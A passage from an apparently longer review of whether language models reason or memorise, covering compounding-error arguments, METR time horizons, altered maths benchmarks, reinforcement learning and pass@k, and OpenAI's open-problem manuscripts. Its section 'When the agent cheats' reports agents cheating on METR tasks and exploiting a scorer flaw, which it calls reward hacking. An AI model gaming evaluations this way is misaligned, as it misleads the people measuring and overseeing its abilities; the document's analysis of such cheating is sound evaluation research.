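
### LeCun's argument and the replies

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied the same calculation to every model that writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. An answer of 10,000 tokens has a 37% chance of staying correct if the error rate is 1 in 10,000, and less than a 0.005% chance if it is 1 in 1,000. LeCun concluded that such models can't be made reliable over long answers without a change of design.

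The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1 move in 1,000 wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes. Lasting errors then occur on 1 move in 10,000, and the chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. Reasoning models often recheck their work in their chains of thought, and an agent writing software can catch errors by running the program.

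Most text also leaves more room for error than a list of puzzle moves. A sentence can continue in many acceptable ways, and a clumsy word rarely makes the conclusion false. If LeCun's assumptions held, an agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and succeeded half the time would have to make fewer than 7 fatal errors per million tokens. It is more likely that agents make many more errors and that most are harmless or get fixed.

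One error can also make the next more likely, which would violate the independence assumption and make long answers less reliable than the formula predicts.

### Carrying out a plan that the prompt supplies

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), and its task tests only execution. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

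They first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning text. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models completed many more turns before making a mistake than smaller ones did, although the task required no extra knowledge and the small models could do a single step almost as well. Size therefore seems to improve reliability in itself, a benefit that one-step questions would not show.

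The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with false ones at a chosen rate. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the researchers inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from next-token training, because a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow errors with more errors. Making the model larger didn't reduce this effect, but recent reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

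Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These numbers are the lengths at which the models succeeded about half the time.

Under LeCun's assumptions, the number of steps H that a model with step accuracy p can complete with success rate s is

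H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy the length rises to 693 steps, and at 99.99% to 6,931. Halving the error rate, for example by improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the length of task the model can finish, though the improvement would look trivial on a test of short questions. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 1 error in 3,000 steps.

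Sinha and colleagues argue that Apple's models also failed at execution, because they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. This is fairly convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. A player who never moves the same disk twice in a row has a choice only on every other move, when the smallest disk can go to either of two pegs. Guessing correctly for 40 moves would take 20 right choices, a chance of about one in a million, so the models can't have been guessing. They might still have remembered part of a solution, since the first 255 moves of the ten-disk puzzle are the same as the whole eight-disk solution.

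Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, are more pessimistic about execution. They gave 12 models puzzles that involve rearranging a list with a fixed set of operations, and fitted an error rate that rises with each step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L,

where ε₀ is the error rate at the start, d is the number of steps so far, and γ/L is the increase per step, about 0.1 percentage points. Unaided models fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 steps. With tools they scored 76% to 94%, compared with 17% to 42% using chains of thought. The researchers attribute the limit to the way attention retrieves earlier information, and found that further training on solutions of the best length hardly helped.

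Their puzzles test the two abilities together, though, because the model has to find the operations and keep track of the list. A general limit of about 30 steps is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 2,100 additions, or with the valid 1,729-step plan it wrote in the planning comparison by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Errors that cluster on a few hard steps

A standard remedy for random errors is to ask the model several times and use its most common answer. This works only if the model is usually right at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this condition holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping.

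They gave models the best strategy in the prompt and asked for each move and the resulting position. This format shows whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but updated the position incorrectly, which would spoil every later choice. In their main comparison, they used a separate request for every step. The model saw only the strategy and the current position, so earlier mistakes couldn't influence it. Models generally did better this way than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Apple's finding that the algorithm didn't help models therefore seems to depend partly on their having to carry it out in one long answer.

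On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at any step. Voting can handle that. Suppose that each vote is wrong 8% of the time, all the wrong votes agree, and sampling continues until one answer is k votes ahead. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + (0.92/0.08)ᵏ).

The chance of a wrong move at each step is about 1 in 1,500 with a lead of three votes and 1 in 200,000 with a lead of five. With a lead of five at every step, the model would complete all 4,095 moves of the 12-disk puzzle about 98% of the time.

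In Checker Jumping, by contrast, the models got most steps right almost every time, but at a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors at those positions more likely, because the wrong answer tends to win. The hard steps also differed between models, so they are not simply the hardest positions in the puzzle. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the version with 16 checkers of each colour, which takes 288 moves, in 96% of runs, but it never solved the version with 15, which takes 255, so no formula based on length alone can explain its results.

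When the votes disagree, LEAD asks the model to write out the next eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the one before, then takes a vote on the disputed move. With 13 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%. A wrong move that looks reasonable on its own may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct it. The models already had the strategy, so LEAD repairs their execution. But it does so by judging a move by what follows from it, which is also how a planner chooses moves, so execution and planning are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest.

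### How METR measures a time horizon

Puzzles count steps, but most useful work doesn't divide neatly into steps. METR instead measures how long a task takes a skilled person. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that range from seconds to many hours of human work, and has AI agents attempt them. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds four times out of five. A horizon of four hours does not mean that the model works for four hours. It may finish much sooner.

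The horizons have grown very quickly:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a revised set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

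METR's original 2025 study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows nearly fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold. Later estimates fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

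If every step had the same chance of error, that error rate would only need to halve every seven months for the length of tasks a model can complete to double every seven months. Sinha and colleagues use this to show that task length can grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step get smaller.

METR needs tasks that a model often fails to place its 50% point, and the current set has too few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, so it gives only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview.

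### The gap between 50% and 80%

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be

289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes.

The curve through METR's two values is much flatter than a constant failure rate would produce:

| Task length for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
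|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 578 minutes | 40% | 25% |

Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed more short tasks and completed more long ones than you would expect from its 50% horizon alone. This may be because the tasks differ in more than length. If the model could never do 16% of the tasks, whatever their length, and failed at a constant rate per minute of task length on the rest, it would have these two horizons. The hard steps in Checker Jumping are a smaller example, because a model that consistently gets one of them wrong will fail the puzzle however carefully it works.

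Another possibility is that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. An agent that has understood the problem and got the program running may be past the part where it was most likely to fail, and a longer task may give it more chances to find and fix its mistakes. Either would count against LeCun's version of the argument, which assumes that every additional step carries the same risk.

The gap may also be partly an artefact. METR had few very long tasks, so a handful of results could flatten the curve, and the model may have failed some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a strict scoring rule. We can't tell from the two horizons alone which explanation is right. The 80% horizon matters more to anyone who can't check the model's work, and it was far shorter than the five-hour headline figure.

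### When the agent cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives three horizons for the model, depending on how one scores the attempts in which it cheated, and METR does not consider the results robust. Such cheating is a form of the reward hacking that Steinhardt predicted.

The way evaluators count cheating can have a large effect on the time horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the agent's success curve were as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's and the shift were the same at every task length, discarding those attempts would more than triple the horizon compared with counting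 them as failures, and counting them as successes would multiply it by about eight and a half.

None of these rules is clearly correct. An agent that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. But agents probably cheat more often on tasks they can't do, so discarding those attempts would remove mainly difficult tasks and make the agent look better. Finding a flaw in the scorer can require planning, as it did in the Hugging Face incident, but the task was meant to measure a different ability.

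### Planning or reliable execution?

The growth in METR's horizons rules out the strongest version of LeCun's argument. Models that write one token at a time now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, which they could hardly do if every small error made the whole task fail. It is less clear how much of the growth comes from better planning.

Better execution alone would lengthen the time horizons. A model that knew how to approach a four-hour task but lost track halfway through would start to succeed once it made fewer mistakes or learned to check its work. Sinha and colleagues' results show that better execution can raise the number of steps a model completes from 4 to 2,100 on a task that needs no planning. Familiarity also matters, because a model may have seen thousands of similar software projects and be able to follow a standard approach.

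But execution can't be the whole explanation. Nobody gives METR's agents a list of steps, so they have to decide what to read, what to write first and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. An agent that designs a database badly in the first ten minutes may discover the problem hours later, when much of its work depends on the design, so choosing well at the start takes planning. Still, an agent can often repair a poor choice by rewriting the code, which is not true of a bad push in Sokoban. Success on software tasks depends as much on recovering from mistakes as on looking ahead.

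Apple's experiment suggests a way to separate planning from execution. Evaluators could give agents a detailed plan written by a skilled person for each task and measure how much their time horizons grew. Very little growth would mean that execution was the main limit, as it seems to have been in the Tower of Hanoi, while a large increase would mean that the agents carry out steps more reliably than they choose them.

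## Mathematics: reworded problems, new problems and what reinforcement learning adds

A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which makes it easy to score and easy to memorise. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains 8,792 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By mid-2024 the best models were solving over 95% of its test problems. But the problems had been on the internet for three years, and few people outside the companies that built the models could tell how many of them were in the training data. Researchers therefore began to alter the problems and measure how far the scores fell.

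### One word problem, altered in three ways

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. He then has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Three kinds of change help to show whether a model that answers "190" has worked it out:

| Change | Altered problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh problem of the same kind (GSM1k) | A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells 50 rolls and gives 4 away. How many are left? | 18 |
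| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | Sofia picks 31 plums on Friday, 47 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does she have? | 140 |
| An irrelevant remark (GSM-NoOp) | Oliver picks the same kiwis as before, but five of Sunday's are rather small. How many does he have? | 190 |

A model that has only memorised the answer "190" gets the roll and plum problems wrong. A model that has learned to put new numbers into a familiar story can solve the plum problem but may fail on the rolls. The remark about small kiwis tests whether the model can tell which numbers affect the answer.

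### Fresh problems and changed numbers

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the 1,205 problems of GSM1k without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a similar number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new problems were no harder than the old ones, since people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones.

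The models with the largest drops did about 8% worse on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral lost accuracy at nearly every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even the models with large drops had learned more than a list of answers. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved over half of the new problems.

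Memorisation seems to explain part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops on the new ones, though the correlation was modest. Two versions of one Mistral model gave that text the lowest and the highest probability of all the models, yet their drops were similar. Developers can also inflate a score even if the test problems never enter the training data, for example by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

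Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test problems out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems even if it has seen the old ones. If so, a small drop doesn't show that the test problems were absent from the training data, because a model that can work out 95% of the answers could raise its score by at most five percentage points by remembering them.

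At Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They kept the numbers in about the same range so that the arithmetic stayed easy. They also made versions with extra conditions. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, for instance, they added a second price cut after 25 minutes and then a discount for bills over $10. GSM-NoOp added a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

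| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With two extra conditions | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 75 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 95 | 89 | 66 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

New names and numbers made little difference to most of these models. Of the 25 models in the study, 21 did better on the original problems than on the altered ones, which could be a sign of contamination. But with only 100 original problems, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a drop of four points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under a statistical test that other researchers prefer.

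The extra conditions hurt the small models much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as one would expect from pattern matching. It is hard to conclude much from this, because a conditional discount may be harder than an ordinary step, and errors compound over a longer solution anyway. The argument also doesn't fit o1-preview, whose score hardly changed.

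### Why an irrelevant remark causes so many errors

The irrelevant remark lowered every model's score in the table by at least 15 points compared with the versions in which only the names and numbers changed. In the kiwi problem, both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. In another problem, a shopper buys school supplies at today's prices, and the text mentions that the supplies were 10% cheaper last year. o1-preview reduced the prices by 10%. Most models did not improve much when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, all without the remark.

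Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and copied steps from their training data. The kiwi error looks like a learned habit. School problems seldom mention a number that the solution doesn't use, so "but five of them" nearly always means that five should be subtracted. But recalling a stored answer would not produce 185. The models correctly carried out a sensible series of steps but included one that didn't belong, which fits the view that they had learned partial procedures. Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion also seems too strong for o1-preview, which ignored the remark and got the right answer 77% of the time.

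These results are dated, since none of the models tested is newer than o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 because they expected school arithmetic to be too easy by then to distinguish new models from one another.

In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on problems that a program generates just before the test. Each of the 44 tasks has more than 10¹⁵ possible versions, so a given one is very unlikely to be in the training data. Other programs check that every problem has a solution and accept any valid answer. The hardest tasks include Sudoku, logic grids and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On these, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama-3.3-70B 27%. Without tools such as a code interpreter, accuracy across all tasks was about 17% lower for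 GPT-5 and about 44% lower for its smallest version.

These low scores are weak evidence of memorisation, because the tasks would be hard even for a model that had learned proper methods. Many of them require search and careful record-keeping, and the large benefit from tools suggests that much of the difficulty was in execution. To measure reliance on memory, researchers need to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar versions of equal difficulty, as in GSM1k. The disguised planning tasks allow this comparison for a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only 5.7% of its score on them.

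### Tracing answers back to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for memorisation by asking which training documents had made two models more likely to give the answers they gave. The models were from Cohere's Command R series and had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The obvious method is to remove one document, train the model again and see whether its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this millions of times. Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function. If f is the log probability of the answer and θ stands for the model's weights, the influence of document x is

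I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here ∇L(x, θ) describes how the document's loss changes with the weights, and ∇f(θ) describes how the answer's probability changes with the weights. The matrix H describes how the overall training loss curves around the current weights, which determines how far one document can move them. A positive score means that giving the document more weight in training would have made the answer more likely. To check the scores, the researchers removed highly ranked documents from a smaller training set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

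They ranked 5 million short documents by influence for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points or solving a linear equation. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may be why fewer of their answers appeared.

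The documents that influenced the reasoning answers often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For the slope questions, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. Documents for factual questions mostly helped with only one question.

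For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample that contained the result of an individual step, but those documents weren't among the 500 most influential. Still, they could examine only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, and they ignored the later fine-tuning. Rare documents outside the sample may have contained the answers and influenced the models more. This seems unlikely for sums as simple as 7 − 4, but the result may not hold for harder mathematics, since the researchers chose tasks that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

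### Remembering a method

To find the slope of the line through (3, 7) and (5, 15), a model can use the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) and get 8/2 = 4. If it learned the formula from training documents, it is relying on memory, but it also has to recognise that the formula applies, put the numbers in the right places and do the arithmetic. A student who solves the problem this way also uses both memory and reasoning, and few people would say the student had memorised the answer.

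So evidence that a model depends on its training data does not settle whether it reasons. The more important questions are what the model remembers and how widely it can apply that knowledge. In Ruis and colleagues' study, documents that helped with slope problems did not generally help with the other kinds of reasoning question. The models seem to have learned separate methods rather than a general ability to reason. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found separate, piecemeal mechanisms for planning.

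A model that knows many methods could still have a more general ability if it can choose and combine them to solve problems that no document covers. The problem with the irrelevant detail about kiwis shows that a model can make the wrong choice even when it can carry out each method. Reinforcement learning might improve that choice, because it rewards whole solutions that work.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own attempts

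To turn an ordinary pretrained model, called the base model, into DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage of attempt i = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation + ε),

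where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes finds. But what the model learns from other problems may help it solve this one later.

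*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, in which models began to reflect on their own work without being told to. Several later studies suggest that base models already do this some of the time, and that reinforcement learning makes it more common.

### What 256 attempts can reveal

To find abilities that a model rarely uses, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt and the attempts are independent, then

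pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success per attempt | pass@8 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 2% | 15% | 99.4% |
| 50% | 99.6% | about 100% |

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time seems unable to solve it on an ordinary test, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The pass@8 column also shows how often a group of eight training attempts would contain a correct answer for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

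Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 40%, but its average pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one set of problems, the largest base model was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts. When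 the researchers trained a model themselves, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

The trained models' solutions did not look new either. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers to two problems, and found those answers fairly typical of the base model. Six versions of reinforcement learning gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model find good solutions more often without extending what it can solve.

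This could explain why taking the most common of 64 answers barely improved GPT-4o's AIME score in OpenAI's tests. A correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts would not be chosen this way, but it would still count under pass@k.

### Luck and hidden reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such GSM8K problems and for 5 of the 6 AIME problems they could judge. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck doesn't seem to explain the main result, although their check covered few of the hardest mathematics problems.

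A model may write a valid solution without having used it to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes as researchers cut off more and more of its chain of thought. If the answer stays the same, the missing text had little effect on it. The paper concludes that rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't ensure that its written reasoning affects the answer or lets a reader verify it.

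### Can reinforcement learning create an ability?

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they examined was too short. They left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base version can do, and work on prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) has since suggested that longer, carefully controlled training can. A trained model has gained an ability in a fairly strong sense if it regularly solves problems that its base version misses in a very large number of attempts, and nobody has shown it solutions. But 256 failures aren't enough to show that the base model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

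Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past the limit by choosing the training problems more carefully. They let each model try every problem up to 256 times and picked out those it solved rarely or not at all. A stronger "teacher" model wrote solutions to about ten of these that the model being trained could barely solve and ten that were just out of reach. Each model trained on these solutions, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. The researchers repeated the process three times with five models of 7 billion or 8 billion parameters.

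Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point, close to what Yue and colleagues had found. The gain is good evidence that the base model's limits aren't fixed, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can raise them, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every number of attempts. The new result suggests that even a few solutions can help a lot if reinforcement learning follows.

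The distinction between creating an ability and eliciting it is also less clear for longer problems. Suppose a proof needs ten separate steps, and a base model gets each one right 2% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model will complete the proof about 11% of the time. The training has only elicited steps the model could already sometimes do, but the model can now complete a proof that no feasible number of attempts would have produced before. Most tests of pass@k use exam problems with fairly short solutions, so they could miss this effect.

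In this example, the model still only combines steps that it learned in pretraining, but much of human mathematics also combines known steps in new ways.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Problems without published solutions are a stricter check for memorisation than reworded school problems. The research organisation Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write such problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them.

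Some of the original problems contained mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scored 97.6% on that version. It later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores come from different sets of problems, but corrections can explain only a small part of such a large gain.

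Scores this high are very hard to explain by memorised solutions unless the problems leaked, which is possible because OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, and a model can sometimes get a numerical answer from a pattern or a computer search without a proof. A high score therefore shows that a model can solve these problems, but not that it could explain the solutions to a mathematician.

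### 722 manuscripts on open problems

Open problems are less exposed to leaks because, as far as the mathematicians who list them know, nobody has solved them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

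The manuscripts claim to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and to settle a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another claimed result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, would restrict where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. Mathematicians have not yet confirmed these claims, and checking results of this importance usually takes months or years.

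OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI had also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 withdrawals and revisions among 722 manuscripts are weak evidence of the true error rate, because few people can have read many of the papers so soon.

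Many of the results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. A proof that passes almost certainly has no logical gaps, which is far stronger evidence than a convincing text. But Lean checks the statement as typed in, so a person must confirm that it matches the original problem and doesn't assume too much. OpenAI acknowledges the results without a formal check may contain errors. An independent group of mathematicians that advised the company says the manuscripts include solutions to hundreds of open questions, but has not endorsed them.

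Readability is a further problem. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a mathematician who complained that he couldn't follow one of the papers and would therefore have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. The same report covers a dispute over OpenAI's September claim that it had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had worked on the problem accused the company of obtaining their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Such disputes matter for the question of memorisation because the main idea in an unpublished solution can still come from somebody else.

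### What solving an open problem rules out

If even a modest share of the Lean-checked results hold up, they rule out the simplest form of the memorisation argument, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. A model might recall a proof from an obscure paper that the people who listed the problem as open had missed, but this is unlikely to have happened hundreds of times. The results would also be hard to explain as practice on a familiar type of problem, because they cover so many areas of mathematics.

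These results don't rule out that the model mostly combines known methods. Some problems stay open because they need a new idea, and others because few people have spent much time on them. Experts will have to read the proofs to find out which kind the model solved. The 372 groups of results amount to about one for every 11 problems OpenAI tried. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't easily tell how much help the model had.

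The results also can't settle the dispute about reinforcement learning. To do that, researchers would have to give the same problems to the base model many times, and OpenAI hasn't released either version. However, the difference between a rare ability and a reliable one matters less in practice for formal proofs than for most work. Lean can pick out one valid proof from a thousand attempts, so a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time could still solve open problems if its developers can pay for enough attempts.

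## ARC-AGI: puzzles whose rules must be worked out

Even a model that proves a new theorem can draw on a vast published literature. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet designed puzzles that such stored knowledge should not help to solve. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The collection, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and two more versions have followed.

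### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this definition, skill at a single task is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system enough practice or by building in their own knowledge. If one person reaches a certain standard at chess after 50 games and another reaches it after 5,000, the first learned far more from each game. Likewise, a Go program that trained on millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent in Chollet's sense.

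A fair comparison must also limit the advantage a solver gets from prior knowledge. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, symmetry, or the difference between inside and outside. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the official tests.

A very small puzzle might have two examples. In the first, a row of red, grey and maroon cells turns into a single grey cell. In the second, a row of blue, yellow and orange cells turns into a single yellow cell. The solver must work out what a row of magenta, green and light blue cells becomes. The answer is green, because the rule "keep the middle cell" fits both examples, whereas "always answer grey" fits only the first. Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids up to 30 by 30 cells, and every cell of the answer has to be right.

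### From grids to games without instructions

| Version | Released | What the solver gets | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
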